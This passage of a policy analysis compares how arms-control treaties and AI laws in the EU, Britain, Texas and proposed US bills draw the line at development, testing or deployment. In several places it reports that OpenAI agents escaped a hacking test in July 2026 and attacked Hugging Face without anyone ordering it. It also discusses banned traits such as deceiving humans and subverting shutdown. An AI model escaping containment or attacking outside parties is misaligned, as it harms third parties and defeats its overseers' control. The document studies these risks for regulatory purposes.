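The Biological Weapons Convention banned some activities that no one could observe. According to Smith, the ABM Treaty limited its ban to work that each side could observe, and knowingly allowed a great deal of other work to continue. SDI had spent about $20 billion by 1990 without clearly breaking the treaty. *Weighing the Evidence*, a 1987 Heritage Foundation paper that favoured the broad reading of the treaty, acknowledges that the programme had been vigorous under the narrow reading, consisting mainly of conceptual designs and laboratory tests.

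The United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate each other's research because neither could hide a finished national defence. A country with a working design would still need to test it outdoors and spend years building radars, launchers or satellites. A biological programme can pass from research to a usable weapon with much less construction. If the convention had applied only from outdoor tests onward, most of the Soviet biological programme would have been lawful.

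The ABM Treaty's record should be discounted somewhat, however, because the technology for space-based defence was immature and the ban on developing it stopped little that either country was ready to do. De Tar cites a 1987 American Physical Society panel that found scientists needed at least ten more years of research just to judge whether the proposed systems could work. Harbour also accepts that both countries' restraint is weaker evidence because the technology was difficult.

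The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it wanted to do work that the treaty banned. In the summer of 2001, a Pentagon review found that planned missile defence tests could violate the treaty. President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal that December, and it took effect in June 2002, after the required six months. Because development was visible, each side had warning of what the other was doing, but this could not keep a party in the treaty once it wanted to leave.

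### Inspections under the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a purpose test like the biological treaty's and a large inspection system. Members must declare any chemical weapons they hold, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain listed chemicals in large enough quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's agency in The Hague, check the declared sites.

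A cheating government would leave its secret plant off the list, so the convention also allows challenge inspections. Any member can ask the agency to inspect any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and it has no right to refuse. The agency's executive council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote. The accused state may protect legitimate secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers.

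No state has requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal how it learned of the site, might face a request in return, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The possibility of an inspection may deter some cheating, but nobody knows how the procedure would work against a government determined to obstruct it. The nearest experience is with biological weapons, where Russia accepted visits in 1992 that Leitenberg describes as essentially challenge inspections with some caveats. Those visits never reached the military laboratories in the period that Leitenberg covers.

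### Does AI have a field-testing stage?

A missile defence has to hit something in the sky, so a serious test needs a range or an orbit and a target that other countries can track. An AI developer, by contrast, can run thousands of tests of a model inside one building. The July 2026 tests at OpenAI became visible to outsiders only because the agents escaped and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which even then did not know whose agents they were.

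The closest equivalent to field testing in AI development is the large training run, which is the hardest part to hide because it needs so many chips and so much power. A treaty could leave small experiments unrestricted and begin its ban at large training runs, much as the ABM ban began at field testing. The comparison is useful but fails in three ways.

One difference is the time left after detection. After a successful test of a space laser, a country would still have been years away from a working shield, so a rival that discovered the test would have had time to protest or respond. A successful training run produces a finished model that the developer can start using the same day, and intermediate checkpoints may be dangerous even earlier. To get a similarly useful warning, outsiders would have to notice the run near its start or notice the data centre being built beforehand.

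The treaties also differed in how much an observer could tell about an activity's purpose by watching it. The superpowers agreed in 1978 that testing a missile defence meant trying to intercept a target on a path like that of a strategic missile. An observer with good radar could judge much of this from the flight, even if Zenith Star's lawyers argued otherwise. A data centre is more like a Soviet vaccine plant than a missile range in this respect, because training a forbidden model looks much like training a permitted one or serving customers.

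The last concerns the research that the line permits. Laboratory work on lasers could not defend a country by itself, but AI experiments can produce working models and training methods that need less compute. These might let a developer complete the forbidden system on a small cluster without ever reaching the visible stage. An ABM-style line for AI would therefore have to move down as methods improved, or the agreement would have to restrict some research as well. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted such research by banning computer modelling of nuclear explosives.

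A trained model is as easy to copy as a germ culture, but training one takes far more equipment than growing bacteria. Before a model is trained, enforcing an AI ban could therefore resemble enforcing the ABM Treaty, because there would be large physical installations to watch. After training, enforcers would face much the same problem as the governments that tried to find out what Russia still had in its laboratories.

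Challenge inspections would be less useful at an AI data centre than at a chemical plant. A chemical inspector can sample a tank for traces of a nerve agent even after the staff have switched off every computer in the building. At a data centre, most of the evidence is in the computers. If the host could log them off to protect its secrets, inspectors could count chips and measure the power supply, but they could not learn what the chips had been computing unless the agreement had already required some record of it.

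The legal disputes apply more directly to AI. Many proposed AI rules refer to today's methods, such as training above a set number of operations. A company with a new method could argue, as Sofaer did about lasers, that the drafters had only the old one in mind. Legislators can prevent some of this by defining the banned system by what it does and stating that any techniques listed are only examples. They would also need to specify in the law when development begins, because the ABM negotiators left that to an understanding that later officials could reopen.

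An AI ban would probably need a defensive exemption too, and the biological treaty shows how much prohibited work such an exemption could hide. Safety researchers may want to build or modify a dangerous model to learn how to detect or control others like it. OpenAI had a protective reason for running its hacking tests with some safeguards off, but a developer seeking the dangerous capability for its own sake could run the same tests and give the same reason. A regulator could partly address this by adapting the biological treaty's quantity test and asking whether the model is larger or more capable than the stated defensive work requires. To judge that, the regulator would need access to the project and people with the right expertise, neither of which the biological treaty provided.

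## Current AI laws: what the EU, Britain and Texas forbid, and at which stage

No AI law in force in the European Union, Britain or Texas forbids companies from building a system on the grounds that it would be too capable. Their bans concern particular harmful uses, such as scoring citizens or producing images of child abuse, and apply at different stages. The EU's bans apply once someone supplies or uses the system. Britain's Parliament has passed a law making it an offence to create such a system. Texas also forbids development, but its attorney general cannot collect a fine until someone deploys the system.

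### The EU's bans begin with supply or use

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its first bans have applied since February 2025. Article 5 lists the forbidden practices, which include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and reading employees' emotions at work. For most of these practices, the Act forbids anyone to place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. Placing on the market means supplying a system commercially in the EU for the first time, even for free. Putting into service means supplying it for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose.

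Article 5 applies even when developers use their own systems, so it covers some systems that never leave their developer. The American bill S.2938 does not treat such systems as deployed. A European company that built an emotion-reading system and used it on its own staff would break the law even if it never sold the system.

The company could lawfully design and train the system first. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, although developers must still follow other EU laws, such as data protection law. Article 2(6) exempts AI that is developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university could therefore keep using such a system in its laboratory for years. A commercial developer, however, loses the Article 2(8) exemption as soon as it supplies the system or puts it to use.

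Testing in real conditions falls outside the Article 2(8) exclusion. If the company tried its emotion reader on office workers at work, the intrusion would be the same whether the company called it a test or a product. For "high-risk" systems, which the Act allows subject to extra checks, a developer can run such a trial if it follows a plan approved by the authorities and, as a rule, gets the participants' consent. Meeting these conditions does not make it lawful to trial a practice that Article 5 bans. In 2026 the EU extended the trial rules to high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices and vehicles, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

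### Duties that start during training

The AI Act does not ban the largest general-purpose models, but some of its duties on their developers start during development. Once a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

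Developers reserve chips well before a large run, so they should usually know in advance that it will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed passes it in about four days. If the cluster's owner waited until then and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the run could already have used more than four times the threshold amount of computation.

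Developers must notify the Commission about these models, but they do not need its permission and can continue training after they send the notice. They must also test the models, reduce serious risks (including those that arise from development), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a developer or have a model withdrawn from the market, but the Act gives it no explicit power to stop a training run.

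The duties also may not cover models that stay inside a company. They apply to "providers", and the Act defines a model's provider as someone who develops it and places it on the market. OpenAI would have had a good argument that it did not have to notify the Commission of the prototype behind the July 2026 break-in, because it never meant to release that model.

### The bans that the EU added in 2026

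The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* mostly simplifies the AI Act, but it also bans AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, or intimate material without the consent of the person shown. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) says the new bans, like most of the older ones, forbid placing such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

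The legislators considered extending the prohibition to an earlier stage but decided against it. In a recital, a passage that guides how courts read a regulation, they wrote that the prohibition should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images, video and audio. An image company needs that capability for lawful products, and a model that can draw people realistically can often draw them naked.

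A provider breaks the new rule if it supplies a system that it intends for making the forbidden material. Even without bad intent, it breaks the rule if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards might include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. Adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A user is liable only for using a system to make the material on purpose.

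The safeguards test lets a regulator act against a general image model even if its maker never wanted anyone to misuse it. It also affects development indirectly, because companies have to build in some safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, before release. But a company that trained a model without safeguards and only stored it would not break the rule.

### Britain's offence of making an image generator

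British law already forbids making or possessing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies at an earlier stage by banning the tools used to make them. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

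A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to cover a file of model weights. Prosecutors don't need to show that anyone produced an image with it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to or connived at it is also guilty. The offence also covers British companies acting abroad.

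Under the Act, a person accused of possessing or supplying the tool has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Someone who received it without asking for it also has a defence if they prove that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A company storing customers' files is not liable if it did not know about the tool and removed it promptly on finding out. None of these defences covers a person who makes or adapts the tool, presumably because it is hard to build something for a purpose without knowing the purpose.

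The phrase "made or adapted for use" limits the ban. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the offence as aimed at models optimised for abuse images. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a general image model was not made for that use, even if someone could misuse it. An offender who fine-tunes a copy on abuse images has adapted it, and the altered copy becomes illegal to possess. The original developer has not committed this offence merely because an offender built on its model.

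Parliament treated "nudification" tools, which generate fake intimate pictures of real people, slightly differently. According to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Childrens Wellbeing and Schools Act*, section 99 covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply them, but possession is not listed.

The image-generator offence, section 72, has been passed but may not yet be in force. The official legislation website still listed it as not in force in late August 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now* explains that only a first group of provisions started in June and that others need further regulations. Another group started in November, but IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* describes it as a set of offences about pornographic images and does not mention image generators. Some coverage has treated the offence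 as already in force. In October, Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reported that the government had already made it illegal to adapt a model to produce such images.

### Why testers need an exemption

Testing whether a model can produce abuse images means trying to make it produce them, and a tester who succeeds has created an illegal image. Once the new offence is in force, a tester examining a purpose-built generator may also be guilty of possessing it. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explained that the existing law either blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

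Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let a government minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they check whether someone built a tool for making prohibited material, or whether an ordinary model could produce it. The defence can cover the image-generator offence and a list of related ones, including those on extreme pornography and intimate images. Ministers have had this power since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect testers until the regulations exist and the testers have been authorised.

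The government's first draft covered only investigations of image generators. A developer could also use the later version to check a new general model. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports abuse images, as possible testers. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that they would be able to assess models before release.

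This exemption matters less under a law that bans only release, because a developer can test a model before the ban applies. When a law bans making and possessing a system, testing it may be a crime, and so may keeping the evidence. The same would be true of a ban on models with a dangerous ability.

The British scheme is stricter than the exemption for peaceful purposes in the Biological Weapons Convention. A state relying on the convention judges its own purpose and defends it later if challenged, whereas a British tester will need permission beforehand. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation. The Home Office also wanted the option of making it a crime to break the conditions, punishable by a fine. The scheme makes it much harder for a developer to do forbidden work and describe it afterwards as safety research.

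Copying the scheme unchanged for the most capable models would be a mistake. An image test mainly produces pictures, which a careful tester can contain and delete. By contrast, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked another company. Authorisation for tests of that kind would have to regulate how the test environment is isolated as well as who does the testing.

### Texas: development with a forbidden intent

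The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) has been in force since 1 January 2026. An earlier proposal would have imposed broad requirements like the EU's. Baker Botts' *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act* describes how legislators replaced it with a short list of prohibited practices and made liability depend on intent. Most of the bans explicitly cover development, but their wording varies.

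| What the system is for | Who must comply | Forbidden acts | Intent or purpose required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Anyone | Develop, deploy | An intentional aim |
| Social scoring with harmful or unfair results | Government bodies | Use, deploy | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying people from biometric data or gathered images without consent, where this infringes their rights | Government bodies | Develop, deploy | Purpose of identifying a specific person |
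| Infringing rights under the U.S. Constitution | Anyone | Develop, deploy | Sole intent |
| Unlawful discrimination | Anyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Develop, deploy | Intent to discriminate |
| Child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes | Anyone | Develop, distribute | Sole intent |
| Sexual text chat while posing as a child | Anyone | Develop, distribute | Intentional development or distribution |

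Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, and the cases are civil, so the Act itself carries no prison sentences. If a company's hiring software rejected far more women than men, the attorney general would have to prove that the company developed or deployed it with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The difference in outcomes is not enough by itself under the Act, so the state would need other evidence, such as an instruction to engineers or a message from a manager who wanted that result. The state would also have to rebut a legal presumption that the company used reasonable care.

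"Sole intent" is harder still to prove, because the state must show that the developer had the forbidden aim and no other. It may be able to do so for a small program for making abuse images that is sold on a forum. But a developer whose model also made advertisements or film scenes would have a strong defence, even if it knew about the abuse and welcomed the revenue. Under the EU's new rule, the same developer could be liable for releasing the model without adequate safeguards.

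The most important limit on the Act's development ban is that the attorney general may not sue for a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. The state can still ask a court for an order against further violations, so the ban has some effect before release. But a developer that obeys the order would pay no penalty for its earlier work, so the threat of a fine does little to deter it from starting.

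Even after deployment, the Texas attorney general must give written notice and wait 60 days before suing. A company avoids the lawsuit if it fixes the violation within that time, documents how, and changes its internal policies to prevent another. Otherwise it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each that could not. The penalty for a continuing violation is $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

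Texas law also protects a defendant from liability for a violation it discovers through testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Unlike testers in Britain, companies don't need to apply for this protection in advance. However, a company might claim that its testers had just found a violation it already knew about.

### How an investigator would find a breach

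Enforcement in Texas begins with complaints. The attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to open an online page where consumers can report violations. A complaint made there allows the state to demand records, including a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, the developer's performance measures, and known limitations. The Act does not list weights or code, but the state can also demand any other relevant documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) says this expansion of the state's investigative powers is as significant as the short list of harms that Texas can punish.

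Consumers rarely see a system before release, so their complaints are a poor way to find unlawful development. An employee might know about it, but the Act defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting in a personal or household capacity and excludes anyone acting in an employment context. An engineer who reports an employer's project may therefore be unable to trigger the special power to demand records. The attorney general could still learn of the project in other ways, and the Act does not require a complaint before the state sends a notice of violation.

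In Britain, police would often find an image generator while looking for child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal. Such images can lead investigators to a suspect whose computer may hold the generator. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new power for border officers to make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse images, and refusing is an offence. The power covers images rather than generators, but a search could turn up both.

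The EU can investigate companies more directly. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act against certain systems, including some built on general-purpose models. According to Abreu Advogados, the office can request information, carry out inspections, appoint outside experts and impose fines. An inspection could uncover internal use of a banned system, but if inspectors found only an unfinished one, the company would not have violated Article 5.

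These provisions have had little time to produce cases. The EU's newest bans are days old, and Texas's complaint page and 60-day notice period make an early lawsuit unlikely. Britain's offence had not come into force by late August. Regulators have so far used other laws against AI-made sexual images. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) describes investigations into a general chatbot that users had prompted to make sexualised images, including abuse images of children. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, investigated under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission investigated under the EU's law on digital platforms. Ofcom could act because the chatbot was part of a social media platform. It might not have had power over a separate chatbot producing the same images, and the government promised to close that gap.

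### Why this works better for narrow tools

A tool made for one crime tends to carry evidence of its purpose. A seized laptop may contain a model fine-tuned on abuse images, a folder of its outputs and messages offering it for sale. The maker has no convincing innocent explanation for these, so a ban that depends on purpose can work. The police can bring a case without knowing much about how the model was trained.

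The same general model can write a school essay or help with a cyberattack, depending on what users ask for, so a seized copy of its weights is weak evidence of why the developer made it. Company records can help, but will usually show a mixture of aims, most of them lawful. Texas's "sole intent" bans would then not apply, and it would be hard to argue under the British wording that the developer had made the model for the harmful use. A ban based on the developer's intent would also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI ordered.

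Another problem is that investigators usually learn about a tool from complaints or seized images, after someone has used it. Finding an image generator late can still protect future victims, because police can arrest its maker and trace other copies. But if a general model could cause a catastrophe the first time someone misused it, enforcers would need to find it before that happened.

Among these laws, the EU's safeguards test suits general models best, because a regulator can test whether a model's protections hold without proving what anyone intended. But the regulator needs a finished model to test, and the provider only has to pass when it supplies the system or puts it into service. A developer could avoid the test by keeping the model in-house and using it for something else.

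## Two US bills of 2026: banning traits and banning data centre construction

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two bills that would restrict AI long before release. Congress has passed neither. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493), from September, would ban AI systems with certain abilities. Its sponsors believe current models already have some of them. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S.4214), from March, would stop the construction of large data centres but sets no limits on models.

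### How the definition of superintelligence changed

Sanders wrote the September bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who introduced a matching House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. The sponsors narrowed their description of the banned systems that month. In early September, it included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance "across most domains".

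Under the earlier wording, a model as good as people at many kinds of work would have been illegal. Under the current wording, it would have to be better than people at most kinds. Neither version specifies whether "human" means an average person or the best expert in each field, and the choice could make a difference of years in when models reach the threshold.

The later description also lacks the phrase about easy modification, so a model one short round of fine-tuning away from superintelligence would not count as superintelligence. The bill partly closes this gap by banning abilities that could lead to superintelligence.

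A system also qualifies if it could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody can test for this directly, so an enforcer would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens. Experts would disagree about how many of those abilities a system would need to overthrow a state.

### The forbidden traits

The bill calls these lesser abilities "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, together with a list of six. According to Schlangen and to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the listed traits include the capacity to:

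- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

A system with any one of the banned traits is illegal. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and deployment includes internal use. The ban therefore covers investors and data centre owners as well as developers.

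The hacking trait would have covered the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, even though that model was probably far from superintelligent. Encrypting the prototype afterwards would not have satisfied a ban on possession, because OpenAI still had the weights.

### The pause, the department and the penalties

Separately from the ban on traits, the bill would pause advanced AI development, based on a training compute threshold. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations stops developers from avoiding the limit by doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers. The EU uses the same figure, but only to impose extra duties. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed would reach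 it in about 39 days.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not already been released. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The bill sets no deadline for this, so a president slow to nominate a secretary, or a Congress that withheld money, could prolong the pause for years.

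A literal ban on modification would also prevent some safety work. A developer that found its released model helping users make a pathogen could not fine-tune the model to refuse. The sponsors would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands, but the department would be least able to do this while it was still hiring.

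The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise the department. The secretary would adjust the compute threshold each year, and the department's rules would require developers to submit plans before starting work and obtain approval before public release.

A person who breaks the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The Standard reports that recklessness would be enough for a prison sentence under certain provisions, and that other violators could be banned from the AI industry for ten years.

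### When a forbidden ability appears only after training

Suppose the bill has become law and the fictional Tarn Labs trains a coding model on 10,000 H100s. The run starts on 1 March, lasts 19 days and uses 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold for the pause, so only the ban on traits applies. On 12 March the software saves a checkpoint that could already greatly speed up AI research, but nobody tests it. On 4 May, after fine-tuning, Tarn's evaluators ask engineers to complete some small research projects. Those using the model finish in a third of the usual time.

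Tarn now has an illegal system, but it is hard to say when the system became illegal. Reason and Roll Call both describe the bill as covering systems that "display" a trait. A prosecutor could argue that the model had the ability from 12 March, so Tarn had been developing and possessing a banned system for almost eight weeks. Tarn's lawyers would reply that the model did not display the trait until 4 May. Tarn made its important decision on 1 March, when it launched the run, but no system with the trait existed then.

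The other verbs apply from different dates. Tarn arguably deployed the model internally on 4 May, since its engineers were using it for research, even though the purpose was to test it. An investor who paid in January funded a company with no banned system, while one who pays in June, after hearing about the test, funds a company that has one.

Whether anyone at Tarn goes to prison may depend on what they knew on 1 March. In American criminal law, acting recklessly usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An internal forecast that the new model would make research much faster would be strong evidence of this. Even without such a forecast, Tarn could hardly claim to be surprised. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the doubling time for AI's software development abilities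 at seven months, or about 3.3 times growth in a year, so anyone who had measured last year's model could have predicted roughly how capable the new one would be.

The same argument would apply to nearly every company at the frontier. If they all know that their next model may greatly accelerate research, each knowingly risks committing a crime by starting any large training run. The trait ban would in practice become a ban on frontier training. The sponsors may want this, but a compute threshold would achieve it with much less uncertainty about who is guilty.

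Tarn's test also produces the main evidence against the company. Before 4 May, the state would have to show that managers ignored a risk, but afterwards it can show that they knew, and its case gets stronger each day Tarn keeps the weights. Tarn's other options are legally risky too. Deleting the model could count as destroying evidence, and Tarn could not prove that every copy was gone. Fine-tuning the ability away means continuing to develop a banned system. Reporting the result to the department might amount to a confession, and neither of the sponsors' summaries mentions protection for companies that report themselves.

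A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Tarn not to run the test. The recklessness standard discourages this to some extent, because a jury could treat a refusal to test as ignoring the risk. The department's own monitoring would help more, since a company gains little by avoiding a test that the government will run anyway. The simplest fix would be to require the test and give the developer a short time to report the result, lock down the model and follow the department's instructions. Britain's law on image generators has a similar defence for people who receive one without asking for it and soon get rid of it. Under this rule, developers would not go to prison for running the test, but they would still lose the model, which would give them a considerable incentive to test less carefully.

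### Does the bill outlaw current models?

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies already make. The sponsors' own press release provides evidence for this. It states that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are abilities on the bill's list.

The pause seems to exempt models already on the market, since it stops the deployment only of unreleased systems. The trait ban, as Schlangen describes it, has no such limit. The pause could therefore allow a company to keep selling a model that the trait ban makes it a crime to possess.

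A court could reduce the conflict by reading the research trait narrowly. To "automate" the process of AI research might mean doing all of it, from the first idea to the finished model, rather than one task. But the sponsors' remark about today's models would count against that reading, and the trait also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" the process. How much that is depends on what someone measures. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

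1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes 40% of a research team's time and a model makes coding ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster. A prosecutor would cite the tenfold speedup in coding, and the defence would respond with the 1.6-fold speedup of the project.

The words "could lead to" are even vaguer. Better memory, stronger mathematics and cheaper training could all lead to superintelligence, and so could most other improvements in AI. This does little harm if the six listed traits are the only ones that count, because developers can check the list. But if the traits are only examples, almost any advance might be criminal, and American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty led to a similar argument over whether its list of components was complete. Schlangen describes the prohibition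 as applying to systems with "even one of those traits", which suggests that the bill's list is complete. The sponsors could settle the matter by deleting the general phrase.

Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Every ban on development does this, including the ban on biological weapons. The objection is a good reason to define the banned ability precisely, but a weaker reason to wait for harm before acting if the first serious harm might be irreversible.

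The sponsors have not denied that their bill affects current technology. In the press release, Casar promises that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or replacing humans in the development of new AI. On this view, a model is not exempt because it already exists. The position is coherent but more radical than the bill's name suggests. In Roll Call, Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs. Interviewed in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he called the proposal common sense and cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence. But support for banning a future superintelligence does not show that people would give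 up an assistant they use at work because it can also find security holes.

Some people inside the industry support the bill anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking personally, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. Their arguments support stopping before superintelligence but don't establish whether this list of traits is the right place to stop. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for a "more measured approach" instead of endorsing the ban.

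### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement (RSI) alone, and thought some Republicans might support it. RSI means AI that designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Casar also posted "Ban RSI" on X, a day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help with research.

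The Democrats will need Republican votes. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by Wiblin, puts the party at 56 of the 100 seats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who has promised to encourage superintelligence, would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks 60 is probably within reach for an AI bill, but that an override would be hard without weakening the rules until they were of little use.

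A shorter bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement (RSI). When the interviewer asked how a ban on RSI would work, Casar pointed to S.5493, but Schlangen says that bill uses the term once and never defines it. On the day the sponsors unveiled the bill, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* described RSI as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". Representative Ro Khanna of California used nearly the same test in September for a planned temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and change its objectives, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

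The words "without human input" would exclude most of what worries Casar. The speed-up at Anthropic happened while many human researchers worked there. A developer could also let agents do almost all the work and have a manager approve it once a week. If the law dropped those words, it would cover an engineer who asked a chatbot to correct one line of a training script. A workable rule would need something in between, such as a limit on how much of a project AI may carry out before a person reviews it, and companies would then argue about what counts as a review.

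A ban on RSI has one clear advantage over a ban on the ability to do it, which is that a company usually knows when it has put a model to work on the model's successor. In Tarn's case, the offence would begin when a manager gave the agents that task, and the law could exempt the short trial in May. Tarn could comply by not using the ability, whereas S.5493 puts it in breach just for having it.

Evidence of such use would be inside the company, mostly in records of what its agents did. Khanna's plan would place independent auditors in every frontier laboratory, who would report to a new federal agency. It would also criminalise disabling logging, containment systems or kill switches. These offences would be much easier to prove than RSI, because a prosecutor would not have to show how far the AI had improved itself.

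Fist and colleagues would rather avoid an outright ban. They want the government to set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research towards work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They think there is good evidence of progress towards fully automated research, but that it is less clear how much such research would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be. For anyone who shares that uncertainty, incentives are a more proportionate response than a ban, but they are weaker against a company that expects to gain more from crossing the threshold than the government can offer.

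### A ban on building data centres

The March bill restricts the buildings and chips that developers need. The Guardian's Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, reported that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted to buy time for strong federal rules. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data centre as buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. The site must also meet one of two conditions:

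- someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale"; or
- it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and its design either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or brings liquid cooling to the hardware.

The power condition describes the physical features of a modern AI cluster without mentioning AI. One server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so two in a rack reach the limit. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, a 20-megawatt site can run about 14,000 of them. At 30% of peak speed, they would perform 10^25 operations in about four weeks.

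From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site. The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly terminated it and met a list of conditions. These laws would have to require federal review of AI products before release, prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, let affected communities reject them, ensure that they create union jobs, and ensure that the wealth from AI reaches the public.

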